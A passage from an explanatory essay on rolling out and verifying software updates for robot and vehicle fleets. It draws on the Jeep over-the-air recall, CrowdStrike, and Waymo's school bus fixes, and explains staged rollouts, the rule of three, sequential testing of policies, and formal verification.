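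The formal recall followed the rollback. On 14 October the company's safety office opened an investigation, and NHTSA phoned to say it had received more than 200 complaints. Two days later the company decided the cars had a safety defect. It recalled 24,238 in the United States and an estimated 1,707 in Canada, and said it knew of no crashes or injuries.

The final remedy took much longer. In *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), FCA US told dealers to stop selling the affected cars and said it expected the recall to launch by the end of 2025. In its letter *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025), NHTSA demanded an amended report describing the remedy. But more than seven months after the faulty release, a copy of the agency's data refreshed on 20 May 2026, *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025), still listed the remedy as under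 development.

The rollback may have made the cars safe to drive before the seven months were over. Hurd (2025), in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes*, wrote that it cured the fault and that owners could drive normally while they waited. The company described its interim measure as "an update to the backend policy", presumably a change on its servers, and it is unclear how that relates to the rollback. A rollback wouldn't change how the hybrid processor reacts to incomplete communication, so another fault in the telematics software could have the same effect unless the final remedy changes that reaction.

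### Minutes to spread, days to repair

CrowdStrike, a computer security company, caused a much larger common-mode failure on 19 July 2024, when it sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its software. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again at each restart before they could download a correction, so somebody had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand.

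CrowdStrike had released new program code in stages but sent this type of file to everyone at once, so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. Robot operators have similar reasons to send maps and settings to the whole fleet immediately, as Waymo did with its flood restrictions. Such files still need testing on a few robots first, even if only for minutes.

Robots that can't restart by themselves would be at least as hard to repair as office computers. One technician who needs 20 minutes per robot would take more than eight working weeks to repair 1,000 of them.

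### From shadow evaluation to the full fleet

A staged rollout limits how many robots a mistake can reach. It often begins with shadow evaluation, in which the new software runs on working robots without controlling them. Both the old and new versions receive the same sensor readings, and the robot records what each would do.

The model weights in release 42, for example, make the gripper hold a soft 2 kg package with 15 N instead of 20 N. In a shadow evaluation, the robot would log this difference while the old software held the package safely. Engineers would still have to determine which force was right, because the log can't show whether the package would have fallen at 15 N. The comparison is less informative for longer tasks because, after the first disagreement, the robot continues from wherever the old software took it, so the new software never has to recover from its own mistakes.

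Shadow evaluation also tends to miss faults in how components interact. Jeep's fault lay in the communication between the new telematics software and the hybrid processor, and a shadow run would have had to block the software's messages to that processor. Running both versions can cause new problems if the robot's computer is too slow to run two policies at once.

The operator next lets the new software control a few robots at a test site, then a small group doing real work under close supervision. If nothing goes wrong, the operator might extend the release to 1% of the fleet, then 10%, then all of it, with a check before each expansion.

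The size of each group determines which faults the operator is likely to find. Suppose each unit has a probability p of revealing a fault during a stage, independently of the others. One unit fails to reveal it with probability 1 − p, and n units all fail to reveal it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one reveals it is therefore

$$P(\text{fault revealed}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Units in the stage | Fault that 1% of units reveal | Fault that 0.1% of units reveal |
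|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 4% |
| 400 | 98% | 33% |
| 4,000 | Almost 100% | 98% |

If each unit has a probability p of revealing a fault, an operator needs about 3/p units for a 95% chance of finding it. A fault that one unit in a hundred reveals requires 300 units, and one that one unit in ten thousand reveals requires 30,000. The larger number is about eight times the number of vehicles in Waymo's flood recall. Running the stage for longer also helps. If p is the probability per day and the days are independent, running 40 units for ten days gives the same chance of finding the fault as running 400 for one day.

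The Jeep case gives a rough idea of p. By 14 October, the company had 235 customer, field and service records that might relate to the fault, equal to about 1% of the number of recalled cars. At that rate, a first group of 400 cars would almost certainly have produced a report within a few days, but a group of 40 probably wouldn't have. The true rate could be very different, since some cars may appear in several records and many owners may not have complained. One report might not have been enough, because dealers at first didn't know what was wrong with the cars arriving on tow trucks.

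### When the units share a trigger

The formula assumes that each unit is a separate chance to find the fault. This is often false, because robots in the same place are exposed to the same weather, holidays and power cuts.

Suppose a fault appears only in heavy rain. During a one-week trial, the city has a 10% chance of heavy rain, and if it rains, each robot has a 10% chance of revealing the fault. A trial of 400 robots then has only a 10% chance of finding it, because no robot can reveal it in a week without heavy rain. The formula gives 98% because it treats each robot's overall 1% chance as independent of the others. Even 40 robots would have a chance of almost 10%, so the other 360 add almost nothing. Spreading the 400 evenly over ten cities with independent weather raises the chance to about 65%.

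Seasonal faults can also go undetected in a trial. A release that mishandles stopped school buses could pass a trial of any size during the summer holidays. Other faults depend on how many cars are running. A 40-car trial during San Francisco's power cut might not have revealed the problem with Waymo's confirmation requests, because the remote staff would probably have answered 40 cars promptly.

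Operators should choose the first robots to receive an update from different cities, hardware versions and kinds of work, not just from the most convenient site. They also need to simulate rare conditions, for example by replaying recordings of flooded streets through the new software or sending a thousand simulated help requests to the remote staff's system.

### The cost of waiting

A slow, staged release is dangerous when the update corrects a known hazard, because every robot still waiting for it keeps the old fault. Whether staging is safer than updating every robot at once depends on how the old hazard compares with the risk that the update introduces a new one.

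Suppose an operator has 4,000 robots and an update that fixes a known hazard. The update has a 5% chance of containing a new fault, which would cause an incident in 1% of updated robots each day. If the operator updated all the robots at once, it would need a day to notice a new fault and reverse the update. It could instead update 400 robots, watch them for two days, and then update the rest.

Releasing to everyone causes an average of 0.05 × 0.01 × 4,000 = 2 incidents. In the staged release, the first group causes an average of at most 0.05 × 0.01 × 400 × 2 = 0.4 incidents, and the chance that this fault would go undetected in 400 robots for two days is negligible. But the other 3,600 robots keep the old hazard for those two days, or 7,200 robot-days.

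| Known hazard | Everyone at once | 400 robots first |
|---|---|---|
| One incident per 20,000 robot-days | 2 | 0.36 + 0.4 = 0.76 |
| One incident per 1,000 robot-days | 2 | 7.2 + 0.4 = 7.6 |

Staging is clearly better for the milder hazard and worse for the more serious one. The two plans break even at about one incident per 4,500 robot-days.

These averages don't account for how serious each incident is or when it happens. Releasing to everyone means a 5% chance of about 40 incidents in a single day, which might overwhelm responders. The 5% is also a guess, and an operator under pressure to fix a publicly embarrassing problem will be tempted to guess too low.

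An operator can often avoid the choice by restricting the robots still waiting for the fix. If a lower speed limit removes most of the known hazard, the operator has more time for the permanent fix. The restriction is also a change to the whole fleet, but it is usually simpler to test than a new policy.

When customers own the machines, testing an update on a first group for two days would add little to the total delay, because installation takes months anyway. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V576* (2026) concerns a separate fault that can cut drive power in Jeep plug-in hybrids. Dealers correct it by installing new software, according to FCA US's *Hybrid Control Processor* (2025). The company began notifying owners in October 2025 and reported 57% of the 91,787 vehicles fixed by January 2026 and 74% by April. Some of the delay may have been the company's own, since the software for some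 newer models wasn't ready when it instructed dealers. A much smaller recall for a software fault had reached 72% of 790 vehicles by July 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V665* (2026).

### Deciding when to stop a release

Before releasing an update, an operator should decide which problems would halt the rollout, because engineers who have spent months on the update will find reasons to continue. A single case of a severe problem, such as losing drive power on a fast road, should be enough to halt it. Less serious problems need a numerical limit.

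Suppose 400 robots normally make a total of eight unplanned stops a day. If the stops are independent, chance alone will produce 14 or more on about 3% of days. A rule that halts the release at 14 stops in a day would block a good update about 29% of the time in a ten-day stage. Raising the limit to 17 reduces this to about 4%. But if the update doubles the average to 16 stops a day, the higher limit has only a 43% chance of catching the problem on any one day, and about an 82% chance within three days.

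The operator also needs a comparison group of robots running the old software in the same places at the same time. If a storm doubles the number of stops in both groups, the update probably isn't to blame. The operator should count missing reports as possible failures, because a robot that can't restart can't report an error. Missing reports from the comparison group would suggest a network problem instead.

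### Two versions in one fleet

During a staged rollout, robots with different software have to work together. Suppose warehouse robots on the old release give way to traffic from their right, and those on the new release give way to traffic from their left. When two robots on the same release meet at a crossing, one waits while the other goes, but if their releases differ, both may wait or both may go. Testing each release by itself would never reveal this. With two versions in service there are three possible pairings, and with five there are 15, so an operator that lets old versions accumulate soon has more combinations than it can test.

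Cloud services must support every version still in use, and remote staff need to see which version a robot is running before they give it instructions. The operator also has to record the version with every incident, or it won't know which software caused the problem.

One advantage of a mixed fleet is that a bad update can't stop every robot. Jalopnik noted that Wranglers that hadn't installed the October update kept working. A hospital with ten delivery robots might likewise keep two on the previous release for a week, so that some deliveries continue if the update fails. This makes sense only if the previous release has no serious fault.

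### Updating in a safe state

A robot should install an update only when its work can be interrupted. It needs a stable resting position, enough charge to finish the installation, and a connection to the operator. The operator should also avoid updating every robot at one site at once, even if all of them are idle, because a failed installation could leave the site with no working robots.

The Jeep failures happened on the road after installation had finished, so installing in a safe place isn't enough. A robot's first supervised movements with new software should include the work it will actually do. Idling in a car park for a few minutes would not have been a good test, since one owner drove five miles between failures.

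Releasing an update just before a weekend also adds to the risk. Bell and Jalopnik criticised Jeep for releasing the update on a Friday, which meant problems appeared when fewer people were at work to diagnose them and some dealers didn't know about the update. If a fleet works at weekends, its operator needs staff available then who can reverse an update.

### Keeping the safety controller independent

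A separate safety controller can protect people from a bad policy update, but only if the same mistake doesn't also disable the controller. Suppose a robot's policy attempts a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours, and its safety controller fails to stop one such movement in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous movement gets through about once in a million hours. Now suppose that 1% of the dangerous movements have a cause that also disables the controller, such as a faulty update to a shared software library. The rate rises to about 11 in a million hours, and making the controller ten times more reliable would only reduce it to about 10, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the shared cause.

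The controller therefore needs separate code, a separate release schedule and, where possible, separate sensors. An operator that updates the policy and the controller in the same week has no proven controller in place while it finds out whether the new policy is safe.

A controller that can only cut the power wouldn't have helped the Jeep drivers, because losing power was the danger. A vehicle on a fast road, or a humanoid on a staircase, needs a simpler way to keep moving until it reaches somewhere safe. A reader commenting on The Autopian's article recalled that Ford's engine computers of the early 1990s switched to cruder fuel calculations when a sensor failed, and had a separate circuit to keep the engine running if the processor didn't start. A hybrid processor designed this way would treat missing telematics messages as non-critical and keep the vehicle driving.

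But every unit usually has the same fallback, so the fallback can also become a common-mode failure. If the industry source quoted after the Wuhan outage was right, a safety self-check stopped more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in traffic.

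## Testing whether the behaviour has been corrected

An update can pass every stage of a rollout and still leave the original fault in place, so engineers have to test for the fault itself. They usually start with the recorded failure and work towards testing in ordinary service, where conditions are most realistic but engineers have the least control over what the robot encounters.

### From the recorded failure to the road

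Suppose a robotaxi slows for a flooded road but then drives into the water, as a Waymo robotaxi did in April 2026. The easiest test is to replay the car's recorded sensor data through the new software. Engineers should run the old software on the same recording first, because if the old version passes, the test hasn't reproduced the fault. If the old version drives on and the new one brakes, the update has changed the decision in this one case.

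Like a shadow evaluation, a replay is informative only until the new software does something different from what was recorded. If the car brakes earlier, the recorded driver behind it won't react.

A simulator can continue from that point and vary the scene. Ten water depths, ten speeds and ten levels of light give 1,000 versions of the failure, and engineers may find that the car stops for deep water by day but not at night. They also need to include puddles that the car should drive through, because a car that refused every wet road would pass all the flood tests. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, describe making this mistake with robot arms. Their safety filter cut violations by 98% to 100% on five of six tasks, but it discarded whole actions, and the robot never completed a task. The acceptance criterion did not count completed tasks,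 so a filter that stopped the robot got a perfect score.

Simulated water may not behave like real water, so the next step is to test a real car on a closed course. These trials can uncover problems that the simulator leaves out, such as spray on a camera or brakes that respond late. But each trial takes time to set up, and engineers can only test situations that somebody has thought of. If the fault has a trigger that nobody has identified, the replay, the simulations and the closed-course trials could all miss it.

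Monitoring in service covers situations in realistic proportions, including ones nobody thought of. It is also the slowest test, and the public is exposed to any remaining fault while the data accumulate. Some outcomes will also be missing from the data. If a remote assistant stops the car at the edge of the water, nobody learns whether the software would have stopped by itself.

Yang and colleagues recommend counting attempts that end in an intervention separately. In their example, 500 attempts include no known failures, but 12 ended in an intervention. The failure rate in this sample could therefore be anything from 0 to 2.4%. The 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3.9% if all 12 are treated as failures and 0.6% if they are all treated as successes.

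### The rule of three

When a corrected fault doesn't reappear, the operator needs to know how much that proves. If the fault occurs at a constant rate of λ per mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect any other, the formula used for staged rollouts also gives the chance of driving T miles without seeing it:

$$P(\text{no failures}) = (1-\lambda)^T \approx e^{-\lambda T}$$

The chance of seeing no failures is 5% when λT = ln 20, which is about 3. If the true failure rate λ were higher than 3/T, the operator would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Statisticians therefore use 3/T as a 95% upper limit on the rate, and call this the rule of three.

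If a fault used to occur once per 100,000 miles, an operator needs about 300,000 failure-free miles to support the claim that its rate has fallen at all. The operator needs about 3 million such miles to support the claim that the rate has fallen tenfold, to less than once per million miles.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this kind of confidence describes how severe the test was. It isn't a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. That probability would also depend on what engineers knew before the test.

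The test is hard to pass even for a good update. If the update cut the failure rate to once per million miles, the fleet would have only a 5% chance of driving 3 million miles without a failure. For a 74% chance, the update would need to cut the rate a hundredfold. A single failure weakens the evidence of improvement but doesn't prove that the update did nothing. With one failure, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/T, so the operator would need about 470,000 miles instead of 300,000 to show any improvement.

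### Matching the exposure

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day covers 300,000 miles in three days. But these miles are evidence that the fault has been corrected only if the cars drove them in conditions similar to those in which it used to occur.

If the fault appears only in heavy rain, which accounts for 1% of the fleet's miles, a rate of one failure per 100,000 miles overall is one per 1,000 miles of heavy rain. The operator then needs 3,000 failure-free miles in heavy rain, however many dry miles the fleet drives. For other faults, the operator should count encounters, such as those with stopped school buses, instead of miles.

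A change in the mix of work can also raise or lower a robot's overall success rate when the robot itself has not changed, so a rise can be mistaken for a successful fix. Yang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a robot succeeds 98%, 95%, 86% and 94% of the time in four kinds of scenario. When the hardest kind grows from 5% to 20% of the work, mostly replacing the easiest, overall success falls from 96.2% to 94.25%, although the robot performs as well as before in each kind.

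To support a claim about reliability, tests must also have used the same version of the software, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). Engineers can sometimes argue that an old version's record applies to a new one, but the paper says this is probably infeasible for machine-learned components, because nobody can explain well enough what has changed inside them. The fleet of 1,000 cars needs 30 days to drive 3 million miles, so if it receives new software every two weeks, no version will reach that total.

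Zhao and colleagues suggest a possible exception for cars in which a simple safety system catches most of the learned software's mistakes. The car's overall failure rate might then stay roughly constant when the learned software changes. They call this a first approximation, since a new version will also make new kinds of mistakes for the safety system to catch.

Old evidence may still be useful when only the conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven through a winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. They start from the judgements that the car has an 80% chance of meeting a strict reliability target in each season, and that summer has a 90% chance of being no more dangerous than winter. They then calculate the lowest confidence compatible with these judgements and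 the test results.

With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the researchers can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, roughly the same effect as 120 more summer scenarios, even though winter driving is probably harder. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence because it can't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable. The method doesn't yet cover software updates, which they leave to future work.

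### Regressions hidden by an average

Engineers also have to check that the update hasn't broken anything else. Suppose they run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 scenarios, and the number of passes rises from 950 to 960.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old version fails | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

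The update corrected 40 failures and caused 30 new ones. If the 40 are clumsy parking manoeuvres and one of the 30 involves a pedestrian at a crossing, the new version is more dangerous despite its higher score. The higher score may also be due to chance, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 28% of the time if each of the 70 changed results had been equally likely to go either way.

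Some of the 30 apparent regressions may also be due to chance. If a policy passes a scenario 90% of the time, two runs of the same version will give different results 18% of the time. Engineers can measure this variation by running the old version twice, and can find the true regressions by repeating each of the 30 scenarios several times with both versions.

The harness, the program that runs and scores the tests, can also change the results. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, on 506 pairs of videos. In each pair, one video showed something physically possible and the other something impossible, such as a solid object passing through a barrier. The model had to pick the possible one under four settings, which differed in how much video it used for its predictions.

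While auditing their own code, the researchers found that the harness had been including meaningless zeros in its averages. Correcting this raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but it changed the outcome of 11 tests. Eight of those went from right under every setting to wrong under every setting, or the reverse.

A second change, this time a deliberate one to how the harness scored the model, altered 214 outcomes. It raised accuracy to 51.1%, even though the number of tests the model got right fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose only because more tests ended in a two-two tie between settings, and the calculation excluded ties. Of the 114 tests that got worse, 43 kept the same majority verdict, so comparing only majority verdicts would have missed them.

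The model's weights were the same throughout, but an engineer who had updated the robot and the harness together could easily have attributed these changes to the robot. The changes may be unusually large, because V-JEPA 2 did about as well as guessing, and a model at that level may change its answers easily. Engineers can avoid this mistake with little effort by recording the harness version with every result and rerunning the old software whenever the harness changes.

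### A camera update that breaks a deadline

Even comparing results scenario by scenario can miss a problem that nobody scores. In another hypothetical example from Yang and colleagues, a mobile robot with an arm receives new camera firmware, and its task success rate stays at 96%. Before the update, 99% of its control cycles, from reading the sensors to moving the motors, took no more than 72 milliseconds. Afterwards that figure is 128 milliseconds, which exceeds the 100-millisecond deadline.

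At least one cycle in a hundred now takes 128 milliseconds or more. A robot that runs about ten cycles a second would miss its deadline about once every ten seconds. Most late cycles do no harm, which is why task success hasn't changed. But if a person steps in front of the robot during a late cycle, an arm moving at one metre per second travels 5.6 cm further in 128 milliseconds than in 72.

Yang and colleagues argue that the operator shouldn't wait for a collision or a drop in the average success rate before restricting the robot's movements, halting the rollout, saving the logs, and restoring the last combination of firmware, model and calibration that passed its tests.

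They also recommend setting separate limits for success, unsafe actions and timing, and applying all three in every type of safety-critical scenario. In their warehouse example, model A succeeds in 94% of trials and model B in 91%. In 1,000 trials with people present, A takes 12 unsafe actions and B takes two. The upper end of the uncertainty range for the rate of unsafe actions must stay within a 1% limit, and it is 1.91% for A and 0.60% for B. A therefore fails, and its higher success rate can't make up for that. By the same calculation, five unsafe actions would also have put a model slightly over the limit.

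### Comparing two policies on real robots

Physical trials are much scarcer than simulations. Suppose engineers want to know whether retraining has raised a robot's success rate from 80% to 90%. They accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding this one if it exists. The number of trials they need for each version is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16+0.09)}{0.01} \approx 200$$

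The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. At three minutes per trial, testing both versions would take 20 hours. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from an 85% one would take about 900 trials per version.

If engineers check the results early and stop when the difference seems convincing, an ordinary statistical test will produce more false findings, because each check is another chance to be misled by random variation. Five evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false finding from 5% to about 14%.

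*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called STEP, which lets evaluators check the results after every pair of trials. They choose in advance the largest number of trials they are willing to run, say 500 per version, and an overall error rate, say 5%. STEP spreads the 5% evenly over the 500 pairs, so each pair adds 0.01 percentage points to the permitted risk of error.

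A program then goes through every possible result, such as 9 successes for the old version and 17 for the new after 20 trials each. For each one, it calculates how likely the result would be if both versions had the same success rate, and it repeats this for a range of rates. It marks the least likely results as stopping points until it has used up the risk permitted so far. All this happens before the first trial, so during testing the evaluators only have to look up whether to stop.

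Two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. STEP, a sequential test, would have separated them after 19 to 23 trials each, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen beforehand. Smaller differences take more trials to detect. One policy put a carrot on a plate in 59% of trials when other objects were often nearby and in 68% when they were rarer, and STEP couldn't rule out chance after 100 trials in each condition. Snyder and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference this size would need a budget of about 500 trials. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

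A test that finds no significant difference between two versions doesn't show that they are equally good. A team checking for regressions learns very little from such a result after only ten trials. It should decide in advance how large a drop in performance it could tolerate, then run enough trials to rule out anything larger.

STEP accepts only passes and failures. A follow-up by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Binary Success*, introduces N-SCORE, which also accepts partial credit and continuous scores between 0 and 1. It keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

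$$X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{old}} \times \big[1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\big]$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and old policies. The number ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each pair counts, and the program adjusts it using earlier trials. For a 5% error rate, the evaluators stop and declare the new policy better when X reaches 20. If the new policy isn't better, X doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20.

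Suppose ξ is 0.5 and, in every pair, the new policy completes 80% of a task's steps while the old one completes 40%. X grows by 20% per pair and passes 20 after 17 pairs. If the evaluators recorded only that both policies had failed to finish, X would stay at 1.

The researchers applied several methods to recorded trials from an earlier study that compared two policies on five simulated tasks and five real ones. The table gives the total number of trials for both policies.

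| Method | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, pass or fail | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |
| WSR, partial credit | 604 | 260 |

N-SCORE with partial credit needed 70% fewer trials than the fixed test in simulation and 43% fewer on real robots. Most of its advantage over STEP comes from the partial credit, because WSR, an older method that also accepts partial credit, did about as well. N-SCORE was clearly better than WSR in some other comparisons, and STEP remained the most efficient choice when trials were scored only as pass or fail.

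However, partial credit can score a dangerous failure above a safe one. A robot that completes seven of eight steps and then drops a kettle would outscore one that stops safely after four, so evaluators should count dangerous outcomes separately. Both tests also assume that trials are independent, but ten attempts in a row with the same badly calibrated camera are not.

These methods compare two particular sets of weights, which is what an operator needs before releasing one of them. They don't show that a training method will work as well next time. Qin and colleagues found that one method's best success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%, depending on the random numbers used in training.

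### Choosing which tests to repeat

A manufacturer with several models and many optional updates can have more combinations than it has time to test. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) built an example with seven simulated vehicles, 22 driving scenarios, and two functions, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Its 224 tests take 59 hours. They wrote five updates that caused failures, such as one that limited cruise control to a tenth of its braking force.

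A method called CRISP uses test results from before the update to choose which tests to run after it. For each test, it records how close the vehicle came to breaking a requirement, such as staying at least 20 metres behind the car in front. After the update, it runs the tests with the smallest margins first. It can also skip tests. If all seven vehicles had similar margins in a scenario, CRISP tests only the one with the smallest margin and assumes the others would get the same result.

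Skipping as many tests as CRISP allows saved 26% to 30% of the testing time, but the share of failures it missed varied widely between updates. It missed none for one lane-keeping update and 68% for another, which made the controller plan less far ahead. For the two cruise-control updates it missed 15% and 4%, and a stricter definition of "similar" saved some time without missing any. The researchers knew this only because they had also run the full set of tests, and an engineer with a new update wouldn't know whether skipping tests would miss few failures or many.

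Changing the order of tests is safer than leaving some out, because every test still runs eventually. On average, CRISP placed failing tests 26th in the queue, compared with 37th for an earlier method, AP-DISC, and about 57th for a random order. AP-DISC found the first failure sooner, after an average of 1.6 tests compared with 3.0 for CRISP. An engineer might therefore prefer AP-DISC if they will cancel the release after any failure, and CRISP if they want a full list of what to repair.

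CRISP works best when an update changes little and the vehicles behave alike. One update cut the following distance from 20 metres to 10, so the old margins were a poor guide, and CRISP took nine tests to find a failure that a random order found in about three. Retraining a neural network could cause the same problem, since it may change behaviour in scenarios where the old policy had wide margins. For a retrained policy, it seems wiser to use CRISP only to order the tests and then run them all.

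### Where formal verification helps

Tests cover only the cases that engineers run. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds in every case a model allows. It works well for small, precisely defined parts of a robot.

Suppose a stop controller has four modes: moving, stopping, stopped and restarting. It also receives three yes-or-no signals, for the emergency button, the radio link and a person nearby. This gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible states. Model checking explores every state the controller can reach and checks that the motors never have power while somebody is pressing the button. If it finds a state where they do, it produces the sequence of events that led to it. For example, a remote restart command might get through while the button is still down, which a test team might never think to try. Model checking could also find faults like Jeep's, in which incomplete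 messages made a processor reset, provided the engineers included incomplete messages in the model.

Zhao and colleagues point out that safety systems with simple jobs, such as bringing a vehicle to a safe stop, may not need machine learning and can then be verified by conventional methods. Learned policies are much harder to verify. Engineers can sometimes use the kind of interval calculation described for certified updates to prove that small changes to a particular image won't change a network's decision. But they can't prove that a car will stop for every flooded road, because nobody knows how to define mathematically which camera images show one.

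Any proof also depends on its assumptions about the physical world. Yang and colleagues calculate how far a robot must stay from an approaching person to stop in time. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.90 metres. If it later reacts 0.06 seconds more slowly, brakes at only 1.2 metres per second squared and locates people 10 cm less precisely, it needs 2.86 metres. A proof based on the original figures would still be mathematically correct, but a robot that relied on it and stayed 2 metres away would be 0.86 metres too close. Operators therefore have to keep measuring braking, reaction times and sensor errors on working robots, even if their software hasn't changed.

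## Robotaxi fixes that were followed by further incidents

Waymo has twice sent its whole fleet a fix for a dangerous fault, and similar incidents followed each time. In one case its cars passed stopped school buses, and in the other they drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported to NHTSA that every affected car had received both fixes, so missed installations can't explain most of the later incidents, and investigators haven't yet established what caused them.

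### How new predictions upset an old rule

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then drove on before the arm had folded back. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known case of the fault. A Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta that day, possibly in the same event. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation, the car came out of a side street and stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to students getting off.

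Waymo told NHTSA that the fault came from an interaction between new software and an older feature that keeps cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

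Suppose the rule is to move the car when the software estimates at least a 50% chance that the car is blocking a bus. If the old software estimated 40% for a scene and the new software estimates 55%, the car now moves, although nobody has edited the rule. This could happen even if the new predictions were more accurate on average. To catch the fault before release, engineers would have had to test the predictions and the rule together, with a stopped school bus in the scene.

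Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating an increase in how often its cars passed school buses. An increase suggests that cars had occasionally passed buses before the August release too, for some other reason. On 30 October the company decided not to wait for its next regular release, and it sent the fleet a hotfix between 5 and 17 November. Cars with the hotfix no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. The update also included other improvements to how cars behave around school buses.

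The chronology that Waymo gave NHTSA includes no interim restriction on driving near schools and no rollback, although the release before August apparently lacked this fault. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, noted that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and wanted the cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. She asked whether Waymo had a fix and whether it would file a recall.

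Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but said its recent fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). There was already some evidence that the fixes were not sufficient. Wessling (2025), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*, reported that the school district had complained of five incidents after Waymo said it had issued updates. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, since the rollout took 12 days. But if Waymo's installation records are right, old software can't explain a further violation on 1 December, which CBT News reported in *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*.

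### A wrong answer from the remote desk

The best-documented incident after the hotfix happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video. A school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, on a road with two through lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

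Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance team the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed, but nobody crashed.

The hotfix was for cars that decided on their own to move out of a bus's way. In January, the car stopped and moved only after a person answered its question incorrectly. This appears to be a different cause of the same violation, but it does not rule out a software fault. The car needed to ask about a bus with flashing lights and two extended arms on a clear day, and it acted on the answer while the arms were still out.

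Waymo could retrain its assistants, show them better pictures, ask a second person whenever a school bus might be involved, or program the car to stay put if its own cameras detect a stop arm, whatever the assistant answers. With the last option, a car that mistook a roadside sign for a stop arm would need some other way to get moving again. The right choice depends on why the assistant answered "No", which the NTSB did not explain in its account. The board has not determined a probable cause. It is also examining other incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

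Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were not Waymo's. The company's safety board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses when it decided on the recall. Such comparisons help to judge how dangerous the cars are, but they don't show whether the fix worked.

### What "most incidents came afterwards" means

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the hotfix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A recall query is an investigation of a remedy, not a finding that it failed. NHTSA opened this one because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

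The severity of this problem is hard to judge without knowing how many incidents there were. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the opening document, notes that NHTSA lists eight citations (traffic tickets) from the Austin district but keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

Although the hotfix did not end the violations, it could also have reduced their rate considerably and still been followed by a majority of them. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months. If the agency's count runs to November 2026, it includes roughly nine and a half months of school after the hotfix. At a quarter of the earlier rate, those months would produce as many incidents as 2.4 months at the full rate, or slightly more than half the total. If the count stops in the spring, the later period is much shorter and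 the majority is more worrying.

### Counting days without a citation

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times. The rule of three shows roughly how much such a record could prove.

Before the fix, Waymo knew of 12 citations that it attributed to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. That period contains 37 weekdays, so the average was about 0.32 citations per weekday. The number of citation-free weekdays needed is

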